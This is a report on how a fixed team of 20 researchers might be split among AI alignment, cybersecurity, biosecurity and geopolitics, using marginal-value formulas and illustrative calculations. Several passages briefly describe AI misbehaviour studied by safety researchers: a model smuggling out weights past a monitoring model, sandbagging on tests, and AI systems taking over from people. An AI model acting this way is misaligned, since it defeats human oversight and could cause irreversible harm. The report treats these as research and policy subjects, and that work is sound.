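# Dividing a fixed research team among AI alignment, cybersecurity, biosecurity and geopolitics

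## The team, the four risk areas and who has to choose

Few people research catastrophic risks, and their work covers several dangers. A laboratory, research institute or charitable funder with a fixed number of researchers has to decide how many of them work on each of four risk areas: AI alignment, cybersecurity, biosecurity and geopolitics. Assigning someone to one area means giving up the work they would have done in another. For example, a researcher who spends the year testing whether an AI model hides its abilities does not spend that year tracking new viruses.

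An illustrative team of 20 researchers, split evenly, has five people in each area. If the director then wants eight people on alignment, three have to come from the other areas. Those areas could drop to four people each, or one of them could drop to two. Organisations usually count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one person employed full time, so two half-time researchers fill one of the 20 places.

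### What the four areas cover

Alignment is research to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The feared catastrophe is that a capable system pursues some other goal, evades the people overseeing it and can no longer be stopped. *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, gives a fair idea of the daily work. One researcher builds a mock computer network to test whether a model can smuggle out a set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while it completes a legitimate task and a second model watches for cheating. Another looks in a model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

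In cybersecurity, the feared event is an attack, planned or carried out with AI, that disables power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure on a large scale. Another risk is that thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model and run it without any safeguards. Some researchers measure the threat by having models attack simulated company networks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such test, a 32-step attack that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Others work on defence, for instance on schemes that give defenders access to a strong model before attackers get it.

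Biosecurity is protection against biological weapons and pandemics, whether natural or engineered. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute published two studies that illustrate the AI side of the field. In the first, researchers tested whether developers can make a protein model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data before releasing its weights publicly. The filtering worked and was selective, though further training by a user might undo it. In the second, they asked AI coding agents to rebuild published biological tools from limited information, because restricting access to a tool protects little if an agent can recreate it. Many biosecurity researchers work on disease surveillance, vaccines or drugs and never use a language model.

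Geopolitics research studies how relations between states, arms races, agreements and the concentration of power affect catastrophic risk. The dangers include war between major powers, a race in which each side drops its precautions for fear of coming second, and AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting, unchecked power. One researcher might work out how inspectors could confirm, without learning a rival country's secrets, that it respects a limit on training large models. Another might study which legal and technical checks would stop a head of government from replacing soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, with AI systems that won't.

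The risk areas overlap. Misuse, meaning harm from people deliberately using an AI system for attacks, fraud or weapons, falls under both cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the smuggled weights in the alignment example are also a security problem.

### The choice in practice

The AI Security Institute is the clearest public case of an organisation that has to choose which risks to work on. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The New York Times put its size at roughly 100 employees in May 2026, while the institute claims more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It is well funded by the standards of the field, but it still cannot work on everything. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will get about $10 million this year.

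The AI Security Institute's agenda lists six risk domains. Three match risk areas described above: cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific abilities that also help weapon-makers) and autonomous systems, which is close to alignment. The other three are criminal misuse, societal resilience and human influence (persuasion and manipulation). Geopolitics has no domain of its own, although the Institute briefs allied governments and helps to write international protocols. The Institute says it favours work on risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government-backed body is well placed to reduce.

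A minister set the Institute's priorities when it changed its name in February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, put chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud at the centre of the Institute's work. He added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. He insisted that the Institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with adding a team and excluding two subjects. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treated the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards defence and national security. Beaumont (2025), writing as the Institute's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, described the change as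 giving it "a clearer, more focused remit".

Alignment probably did not lose out to misuse by much. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. A year later the AI Security Institute announced grants to 60 alignment projects, from a fund that it and its partners had increased to £27 million. Outsiders cannot easily see how many staff sit in each team, and publications are a poor guide. Between January and October 2026 the Institute's blog carried about ten posts with "cyber" in the title and two labelled Chem-Bio, but the Institute deliberately keeps the details of its dual-use science work out of its agenda, so a team that publishes little may still be large.

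The British government has also had to divide money among the areas. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, most of it for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. It also lists £60 million for AI-driven cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in national infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents. Biosecurity got the largest single sum, but not necessarily the most researchers, because laboratories and medical countermeasures cost far more per scientist than a desk and a computing budget. None of the items the Treasury lists under AI security pays for research on arms races or agreements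 between states.

In an August 2026 post, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move took no one from the other risk areas, but it presumably slowed work on the company's products. Anthropic probably chose these areas because of the engineers' skills as well as its own priorities. An engineer who builds software for customers can start making that software more secure fairly soon, but would need years to become useful in work on pathogens.

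### How many people already work on these problems

A director deciding where to place 20 people will want to know how many others already work in each area. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the fullest estimate for AI, with about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical workforce and about 30% to the non-technical one.

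These numbers are rough. For each organisation, McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what he described as an intuitive guess. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 in his table, and another noticed that he had listed the same organisation twice. He conceded that he might be missing staff at large companies who work on safety only some of the time. His technical table also lists 50 people at the AI Security Institute, half the number the Institute now claims, though growth since 2025 may explain part of the difference.

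A more worrying comment came from a reader who noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, as if he had missed people the first time. If the current count is also missing people, the reader argued, it should be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese replied that the increase was partly due to his new model, which assumes that each organisation has always had its present size. This inflates the past figures but doesn't affect the present one. He agreed, however, that he had also added organisations he had previously left out. The true technical figure could well be some hundreds higher than 600, and it seems unlikely to be much lower.

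The count does not divide neatly into the four risk areas. McAleese labels five organisations "AI security", with 21 FTEs between them. If the illustrative team of 20 all joined them, that group would almost double, whereas technical AI safety as a whole would grow by about 3%. But the figure of 21 understates the number of people working on cybersecurity. It leaves out the entire commercial security industry, the security staff of the AI companies (Anthropic's 150 engineers alone are seven times as many), and people at testing bodies, such as the AI Security Institute, whose work on cyber-attacks is labelled "evals".

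McAleese has no category for biosecurity because his subject is AI. Grant spending is a weak substitute for a headcount. Open Philanthropy, a large funder in both fields, put roughly 4% of its 2024 grants into biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18% into risks from advanced AI. Those figures cover only one funder and leave out the public health agencies and university departments whose work also lowers the risk of a pandemic. Geopolitics is included in the 500 non-technical FTEs but not counted separately. The largest entry there, with 50 people, is the European AI Office, which mostly administers a regulation, and the list also includes campaign groups. A director who wants the number of people working on arms races or on AI-enabled takeover would have to go through the list organisation by organisation.

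### Why the headcount stays fixed while money grows

This report treats the number of researchers as fixed, which may seem odd because funding has been rising fast. In *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* (October 2025), DSIT promised the AI Security Institute £240 million over the years to 2029/30, and the 2026 Budget added £120 million.

Funding adds beginners to the field much faster than it adds experienced people. Training fellowships in AI safety should turn out between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field in McAleese's count. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but most graduates are early in their careers and need guidance from senior researchers, who are scarce. Employers respond by hiring only people who can already work alone, so the field is short of both junior posts and senior researchers. Research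 managers, who could multiply what a group of juniors produces, are among the hardest people to find.

Hiring is even harder for public bodies because they pay less than AI companies. The AI Security Institute can offer staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. If the director of the illustrative team doubled its budget, the existing 20 members would have to train most of the people who joined in the first year, and output might fall for a while.

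The shortage also differs between areas. Few programmes train people for AI security, although AI companies advertise heavily for them. Government policy posts often require citizenship, a security clearance or residence in a particular capital. The 20 researchers are therefore less interchangeable than they might seem. Someone who moves from alignment to biosecurity may need a year to learn the new field, and their alignment work is left undone.

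A fixed headcount is an approximation that holds for a year or two but much less well over five, by which time this year's fellows will be senior. Research agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step research tasks with little human direction, could make headcount less of a limit sooner.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

People who compare causes professionally, mostly at foundations and in the effective altruism movement, usually ask three questions about each. One is scale, meaning how likely the catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity is a smaller problem than an equally likely one that kills everyone, and how much smaller depends on how much one values future generations. Some of the probabilities come from surveys of experts, who disagree widely.

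Neglectedness is how few people and how little money a problem already has. It matters because early researchers tend to take the most promising projects, so a newcomer usually adds less to a crowded field than to an empty one. Marginal value measures this as the risk reduction from adding one more researcher to an area, given who is already there. The AI Security Institute used a similar argument in a job advertisement for a new team on the risks of AI agents, writing that models of how people might lose control of such agents "remain far less developed" than those for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. However, neglectedness can be misleading, because some fields are empty only after able people tried them and made no progress.

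That possibility falls under the third question, tractability, which is how much of the problem additional work would solve. This is the hardest question to answer from outside, because the answer depends on what researchers will discover and, for geopolitics, on whether governments will listen. It also depends on the team. Wastewater monitoring for new pathogens may be very tractable for a group of microbiologists and nearly intractable for 20 people who have only trained neural networks.

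## How a split is calculated

A director can divide the team by combining scale, neglectedness and tractability into one number for each risk area, the marginal value of another researcher there. Suppose the newest person on alignment reduces risk by two units a year, and an extra person in biosecurity would reduce it by three. Moving one researcher from alignment to biosecurity would then reduce risk by one more unit a year. After that move, the next person added to biosecurity will probably reduce risk by less than three units, and losing another person from alignment would increase it by more than two, because alignment's least valuable project has already been dropped. The director keeps moving people until no move reduces risk further. At that point, an extra researcher would be worth the same in every area that has researchers, and no more than that in any area that has none.

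Even the most dangerous of the four areas can end up with nobody from the team if enough outsiders already work on it.

### Cotton-Barratt's model

To apply the rule, the director needs some estimate of marginal value. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gets one by multiplying two probabilities:

value of extra work = p × m

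Here p is the probability that the world will face the risk, and m is the probability that one extra unit of work solves the problem. If p is 10% and one more researcher-year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the problem, that year of work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt compares only existential catastrophes. A director who also cares about smaller disasters has to multiply the probability of preventing each disaster by the harm it would do.

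Most people can at least guess at p, but m is much harder to estimate. Cotton-Barratt makes it proportional to 1/r, where r is all the relevant work that anyone will do on the problem before the world needs the answer, so doubling r halves the value of an extra researcher. His full version adds a term that depends on how unsure researchers are about the problem's difficulty, and another for how useful today's work will turn out to be, since people who start early often prepare for the wrong version of the danger.

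Everything except r can go into a single weight, w, the size of the risk multiplied by how readily research reduces it. If outsiders contribute r and the team has x people in the area, the next researcher is worth w/(r + x). Adding up these values for everyone the team has in the area gives the area's total benefit, w ln(r + x), apart from a constant that doesn't affect the split.

### Why a logarithm

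The logarithm comes from not knowing how hard a problem is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts from a problem that people solve completely once their total effort reaches some threshold, and not at all before. Nobody knows the threshold, even to the nearest factor of ten. A rough test for this much uncertainty is that no tenfold range should seem more than about 30% likely to contain the threshold.

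Take a problem that might need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Without better information, the threshold is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 10,000 and 100,000. The chance that people have solved the problem after z researcher-years is then

ln(z/10) / ln(10,000)

and each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years costs ten years of somebody's work. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 costs 50,000 years and buys the same improvement. One extra researcher-year adds 1/(9.2z), where 9.2 is the logarithm of 10,000, and this is where Cotton-Barratt's 1/r comes from.

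The wider the range of possible difficulties, the less likely it is that any one team will make the difference. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against replacing the range with a best guess. A director who was sure that a problem needed 70 researcher-years and that outsiders would supply 60 would expect 20 more to solve it. With the range above, going from 60 to 80 raises the chance of a solution by only about 3 percentage points. That could still justify the work if the catastrophe is bad enough.

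Cotton-Barratt argues that returns to effort are still logarithmic in a real field, which contains many problems rather than one. He assumes that the problems' difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers clear the easy problems first, each batch takes about ten times as much effort as the one before and brings a similar benefit. He tested this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers working on all of them at once. Under logarithmic returns, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units should have halved the value of the next unit. It fell by a factor of only 1.4, because the list was running out and the remaining effort became more concentrated. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9, close to the predicted 2.

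Some historical evidence also supports logarithmic returns. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed the same pattern, although he concedes that researchers using up the easy ideas may not be the whole explanation. These examples come from large, established sciences, so they are weak evidence about a field like the study of AI-enabled takeover, which is small and new.

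### Where the logarithm fails

The formula breaks down near zero effort. Because 1/r grows without limit as r shrinks, it implies that the first researcher in an empty field is infinitely valuable. In practice, the first few people in a field often achieve very little. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gave the example of funding a COVID vaccine. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have made no visible difference to the chance of vaccinating billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Another commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation that could take funding for it.

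In young fields that already have some researchers, returns may fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in various fields with the total number of contributors. The first number grew with the logarithm of the second in mature fields, and with something closer to its square root in new ones. Returns can also fall faster. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* explains that if some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others and researchers take the best first, their progress approaches a ceiling.

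Some work also needs a minimum number of people. Two may be too few to run a biology laboratory or to attack a realistic company network. A problem can also combine a puzzle of unknown difficulty with a large, predictable amount of routine work that must be done before anyone can succeed. In such cases the director should compare whole plans, such as a group of four against no group, because adding people one at a time will make every small group look useless.

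### Splitting the team of 20

The numbers in this example are illustrative, including the weights, which are 10 for alignment, 2 for cybersecurity, 3 for biosecurity and 5 for geopolitics. Suppose first that nobody outside the team works on any of these problems. One more researcher in an area is then worth w/x, where w is the area's weight and x is the number of people already working on it. This value is the same in every area when the team is divided in proportion to the weights. The team has 20 people and the weights add up to 20, so the split is 10/2/3/5 and one more researcher would be worth 1 in any area.

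The example can also include outside effort, with 60 people on alignment, 10 on cybersecurity, 10 on biosecurity and 20 on geopolitics. Before the team places anyone, an extra researcher is worth 10/60 = 0.167 in alignment, 2/10 = 0.2 in cybersecurity, 3/10 = 0.3 in biosecurity and 5/20 = 0.25 in geopolitics. The first researcher therefore goes to biosecurity, although its weight is less than a third of alignment's.

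The director can fill the places in order:

- The first two people go to biosecurity, which lowers its marginal value to 3/12 = 0.25, level with geopolitics.
- The next eight go to these two areas, three to biosecurity and five to geopolitics. Both are then at 0.2, level with cybersecurity.
- Of the last ten, two go to cybersecurity, three to biosecurity and five to geopolitics, which brings all three down to 0.167.

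The result is 0/2/8/10.

| Risk area | Weight | Outside effort | Value of first recruit | Team | Whole field | Value of next recruit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | 10 | 60 | 0.167 | 0 | 60 | 0.167 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 10 | 0.200 | 2 | 12 | 0.167 |
| Biosecurity | 3 | 10 | 0.300 | 8 | 18 | 0.167 |
| Geopolitics | 5 | 20 | 0.250 | 10 | 30 | 0.167 |

A shortcut is to divide the whole field of 120 people, including the team, in proportion to the weights, which gives 60/12/18/30. Subtracting the outsiders in each area then leaves the team's split. If the result for an area is negative, the director assigns nobody to it and repeats the calculation for the other areas. This is necessary because the director can't withdraw other people's researchers.

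A team of two would work only on biosecurity. Simnegar's *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* makes the same point about charitable donations, using the example of an investor called Alice. She controls $1 million of a shared $10 million portfolio and wants the whole portfolio to be 70% stocks and 30% bonds. The other nine managers plan to buy only stocks, so Alice should put her entire million into bonds, even though she prefers stocks.

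A reader objected that this is uncooperative. If half of 100 managers want only stocks, half want an even mix of stocks and bonds, and each invests according to their own view, the combined portfolio is 75% stocks. If the second group buys only bonds to compensate for the first, the portfolio is 50% stocks, exactly the mix the second group wanted. The managers would also have a reason to hide their plans. A more ordinary problem for research directors is that several of them may fill the same gap. If five institutes of 20 people each made the illustrative calculation above without talking to one another, they would put 40 people into biosecurity, twice the gap for all five together, and none into alignment, where 40 should have gone.

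The calculation also depends on whose work counts as outside effort. Another of Simnegar's readers had been thinking about projects to protect democracy. The area looked almost empty judged by effective altruist funding alone, but large and well funded judged by worldwide spending. For a director, outside effort is the work of anyone reducing the same risk, whatever they call it. In geopolitics, that could include some diplomats and arms-control officials, but certainly not all.

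Finally, the calculation treats outside effort as fixed. Cotton-Barratt also makes this assumption and thinks it is roughly right in the very short term. Later, good results may attract other people to the area, or other funders may leave because they see that somebody has filled the gap.

### How fragile the answer is

In the illustrative example, alignment gets no researchers, but only just. Once all 20 are assigned, its marginal value exactly equals that of the other three areas, so a 21st researcher could go to any of the four. Raising alignment's weight from 10 to 12 moves five or six people into it, and doubling the weight to 20 gives a split of about 18/0/2/0. Lowering the weight below 10 changes nothing, because alignment already has nobody.

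The estimates of outside effort matter just as much. If 40 outsiders work on geopolitics rather than 20, an extra person there is worth only 5/40 = 0.125. All ten of the team's geopolitics researchers would then move to other areas, about seven of them to alignment. An error of that size is quite possible because the existing headcounts are rough.

The assumed returns curve may matter most. If benefits grow with the square root of effort instead of its logarithm, and the director keeps the same four illustrative weights, all 20 people go to alignment. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a weight means something different when it multiplies a square root. Still, the split depends heavily on returns falling as fast as the logarithm implies. When they fall more slowly, the size of a risk matters more relative to how crowded its field is.

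*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that tractability varies less between problems than people think. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times as much effort for the same progress, and one ten times more tractable would be solved after a single doubling. Most problems that people seriously consider should lie between these extremes, unless they are impossible or nobody has any idea how to begin. Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion from his own formula, in which tractability depends on the logarithm of how much work may remain. A 100x range is useful to someone comparing problems whose scale differs a millionfold, but much less useful to the director of the illustrative team, because a factor of two moved 18 people.

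The benefit changes much less than the split does. In the illustrative example, the 0/2/8/10 split adds 4.16 units of benefit to what outsiders achieve. An even split of 5/5/5/5 adds 3.94, or 95% as much. Putting everyone on alignment adds 2.88, or 69%. If the director gives alignment a weight of 10 when its true weight is 20, the 0/2/8/10 split yields 72% of the best possible gain and the even split yields 82%. Putting the whole team in one area is therefore a bigger risk than assigning a few too many or too few people to each.

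This also makes minimum team size easier to handle. If two people are too few for a useful cybersecurity group, the director can raise the number to four or drop the group. Either change reduces the illustrative gain by less than 1%.

### Comparing shares of people with shares of risk

An argument from an online forum a few years ago applies the same logic with almost no mathematics. About 18% of committed effective altruists worked on AI alignment and 4% on biosecurity, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of extinction over the next century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, a ratio of 3 to 1. On this argument, AI alignment had 4.5 times the people for 3 times the risk, so some of those people should move to biosecurity.

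The comparison is sound, but it supports only a small move. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the best split of people matches the ratio of the risks, and an extra person in biosecurity would have been worth 1.5 times as much as one in alignment. Moving one in twelve alignment researchers to biosecurity would have changed the two shares from 18% and 4% to 16.5% and 5.5%, which is exactly 3 to 1.

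But the argument leaves out tractability and the cost of retraining, and it counts only members of the effective altruism movement, not everyone who works on pandemics. The headcounts are also rough and out of date. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) describes its 2019 estimates of people and money by area as extremely rough. By May 2024, Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, had the impression that at least 60% of the movement's resources for catastrophic risk went to AI safety, and that even people in biosecurity focused largely on the overlap between AI and biology.

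In a more recent version, the gap between the risks is much larger. Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, estimated the existential risk from AI at 20–30% and from biology at 1–3%, but still thought that a number of generalists should probably leave AI for biosecurity "on the current margin". If the two fields were equally tractable, the midpoints of her ranges would support that move only if AI had more than 12 times as many people as biosecurity. She gave no headcounts, and part of her case was that biosecurity is more tractable, because there is straightforward work to do on pathogen detection and stockpiles of protective equipment. She also said she relied largely on a colleague for the biological estimate.

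Cotra's readers challenged both sides of the ratio. elifland asked whether a comparison of existential risks missed other reasons to work on AI, such as preventing AI-enabled coups and making a good future better. David Thorstad thought there was little evidence that biology poses an existential risk, and if he is right, the weight on biosecurity is far too high. Cotra thought that most generalists in AI work on takeover by AI systems or on ordinary misuse, and that this work could be compared fairly directly with biosecurity. That answers elifland's objection for those people, but a director deciding whether to hire for geopolitics would have to include coups in the comparison.

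### Skills and the cost of moving

The formula so far assumes that researchers lose nothing by changing areas. Cotra addressed generalists and people with a background in engineering or the hard sciences because they would lose less by moving. To account for this loss, the director multiplies marginal value by the researcher's productivity in the new area relative to their present one.

On the illustrative figures from before the team places anyone, an alignment specialist who would be 30% as productive in biosecurity should stay in alignment, because moving is worth 0.3 × 3/10 = 0.09 and staying is worth 10/60 = 0.167. Moving to biosecurity is worthwhile only for a specialist who would be at least 56% as productive there. The threshold is 67% for geopolitics and 83% for cybersecurity. These thresholds rise as the team fills the gaps, and all reach 100% once the team has split 0/2/8/10.

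A director needs to know who is on the team to calculate the split. If all 20 were alignment specialists who were only 30% as productive in the other fields, the best illustrative split would be 20/0/0/0. Even the last of them would be worth about 0.125 in alignment, compared with 0.09 for the first to move to biosecurity. The 0/2/8/10 split is better read as a hiring plan, or as the answer for 20 people who could work equally well in any of the four fields.

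*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines how much productivity researchers lose when they change fields, using 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents. Its abstract reports that the impact of new work "steeply declines" the further researchers move from their previous research. According to a summary by Nature Asia, large moves also made a paper harder to publish and less likely to be among the 5% most cited.

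*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes who changed discipline faced a penalty similar to that for established scientists. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation letter from someone who had published in the new discipline removed roughly three quarters of the penalty at admission, though the evidence was only suggestive. If the pattern extends to research teams, a director who wants to move alignment people into biosecurity should first hire someone who already knows the field. However, the letter may have reassured the admissions committee without making the applicant better prepared.

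By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) found that scientists who changed direction more were more likely to see their citations rise. One explanation is that they moved into "hot" fields, where every paper gets more citations. The COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists from many fields switched to studying the virus, suggests that both effects can be real. Papers on COVID-19 generally had a high impact, but Hill and colleagues estimated that it fell sharply with the author's distance from their original field. In the formula's terms, a researcher can gain from a field's high marginal value while losing productivity. None of these studies measured reductions in catastrophic risk, so the 30% in the example remains a guess.

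People also become more productive as they learn a new field. If the specialist works at 30% in the first year and at full productivity afterwards, two years in biosecurity contribute 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39, against 0.33 for two years of alignment, so the biosecurity total overtakes the alignment total during the second year. If their productivity levels off at 60%, this takes almost seven years. The director therefore needs to know how productive the person will eventually become more than how slowly they will start.

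If the specialist later returns to alignment and needs another year at 30% productivity to catch up, they must stay in biosecurity for about two and a half years for the round trip to be worthwhile. The move also isn't worthwhile if outside effort in biosecurity grows from 10 people to 20 while the specialist retrains, because a fully productive researcher there is then worth 3/20 = 0.15, less than the 0.167 they gave up.

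A director who reassigned staff every year to match a new split would therefore do a lot of damage. New estimates could easily double the weight on alignment one year and halve it the next. In the illustrative example, following them would mean moving 18 people back and forth. Adjusting through new hires and departures is less disruptive, with existing staff moved only when the gap between the current and calculated splits is large and likely to last. Computing budgets and grants can follow the estimates more closely because, as Cotton-Barratt notes, money is more flexible than labour.

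### Risks that may come soon

In the original model, outside effort includes all the work that people will do before the world needs a solution. A danger that arrives early leaves less time for that work. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt used this to compare AI safety research that would help if roughly human-level AI arrived "soon" (within 20 years) with research that would help if it arrived "later" (in 20 to 70 years). He wrote that almost everyone thought "later" was much more likely. But many people would have the chance to prepare for "later", while only those already working could prepare for "soon".

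He collected estimates from researchers at his institute and used the medians. They thought AI 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later. Work on the early scenario was 1.5 times as relevant, because researchers could see more clearly what they would need. The later scenario would eventually receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about 3.3 times as much.

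This calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do in future. Cotton-Barratt also built a growth model in which today's work attracts more. In that model, raising the total work done so far by 1% keeps the total 1% higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns an extra 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so the early scenario loses its advantage. The amount of past work matters instead, because one person adds a larger percentage to a smaller field. The median estimate was that the later scenario had already received three times as much work as the early one. That favours the early scenario, but not by enough to make up for its lower probability. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, or about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the later scenario.

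The two models differ in whether they assume that research brings in more researchers. Cotton-Barratt meant them to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between. The inputs are also uncertain. He had eight estimates of the relative likelihood, from 0.17 to 1.7, and only five estimates for each of the other quantities. Using the lowest estimate for every input in the direct-value calculation gives a ratio of about 8 to 1 in favor of "later", and using the highest gives about 150 to 1 in favor of "soon". He was hesitant to take the results at face value, and his firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude.

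The probabilities are now out of date, since more than half of the 20-year window has passed, but the structure still applies to a choice between risk areas. In the illustrative example, suppose outsiders keep working at the same rate, and the world needs alignment solved in 5 years and better pandemic defences in 15. By their deadlines, alignment will have received 60 × 5 = 300 researcher-years and biosecurity 10 × 15 = 150. An extra researcher-year is then worth 10/300 = 0.033 in alignment and 3/150 = 0.02 in biosecurity, so alignment now ranks above biosecurity instead of below it.

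*Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out, though, that some risks, such as asteroids, are spread roughly evenly over time. Natural pandemics are probably closer to that pattern than to a single deadline. A disease surveillance system built this year could help in every year it runs, so the 0.02 is probably too low.

Timing also affects what the people in each area should do. If a danger is decades away, a senior researcher may achieve more by training others than by doing research, because the trainees will have time to become productive and train others in turn. If the danger may arrive within a few years, most of that benefit would come too late.

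## The case for putting most of the team on alignment

In the illustrative example, alignment gets nobody because 60 outsiders already work on it. Those who want most of the team there have to show that its weight of 10 is too low, or that much of the outside work doesn't address the real danger. They argue that people who lose control of a capable AI system may never get it back, that such systems could arrive within years, and that companies train them in a way that can teach them to cheat. They add that few people outside the field can work on the problem, yet a solution would also help against cyber-attacks, pandemics and conflict.

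### A loss that may be permanent

Paul Christiano made this case in the three Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke in a personal capacity.

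Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, instead of people. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. Even if nobody died, people would lose the power to govern themselves.

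After most cyber-attacks and pandemics, people can repair the damage and prepare for the next one. An AI takeover would leave no such chance, which is a strong reason to give it more weight than a disaster with the same immediate death toll. But the worst outcomes in other areas may be permanent too. An engineered pandemic could in principle kill everyone, and a dictator with an army of obedient machines might never lose power.

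### Christiano's probabilities and timeline

Christiano's main claim is that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He gives no single number for that risk, because nobody has a model or a set of comparable events from which to calculate one. He does estimate that if developers built AI as quickly as they could, in the easiest way, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hopes the true probability is much lower, since he does not expect them to go that fast, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

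The coin flip therefore describes a course that Christiano expects the world to avoid at least partly, so a director shouldn't use it as the p in Cotton-Barratt's formula. Some of his other figures fit the formula better. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats estimates he gave in September of a 4% chance that people catastrophically lose control within one year and a 15% chance within three. In a November interview, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. He may have become more worried, or he may have been giving much the same answer less precisely.

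His timeline depends on AI companies handing their research over to their own systems. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress keeps accelerating. Two months before the lectures, he gave this a 50% chance. He now says about two thirds, with low confidence. As evidence of the current pace, he cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about 10 hours. A year ago AI systems completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and now they complete about 40%. In the interview he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) will arrive within a year if companies do not slow down.

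BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes the board member's argument from mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more progress in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He argues that machine learning resembles mathematics and so could see a similar jump, though he conceded that it is messier and more held back by shortages of computing power. Outsiders can't easily check his view because much of the evidence is private. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reached a similar conclusion, but they could not publish the results.

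A short deadline favours alignment only over risks with longer deadlines. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that the world needs alignment solved in three years. Outsiders will have contributed 60 × 3 = 180 researcher-years by then, so an extra researcher-year is worth 10/180 = 0.056. That is almost three times the 0.02 for biosecurity with a 15-year deadline. But the same AI systems may also bring on the dangers that geopolitics researchers study. Geopolitics would then have a three-year deadline too, and an extra researcher-year there would be worth 5/60 = 0.083, more than in alignment.

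### How training can teach cheating

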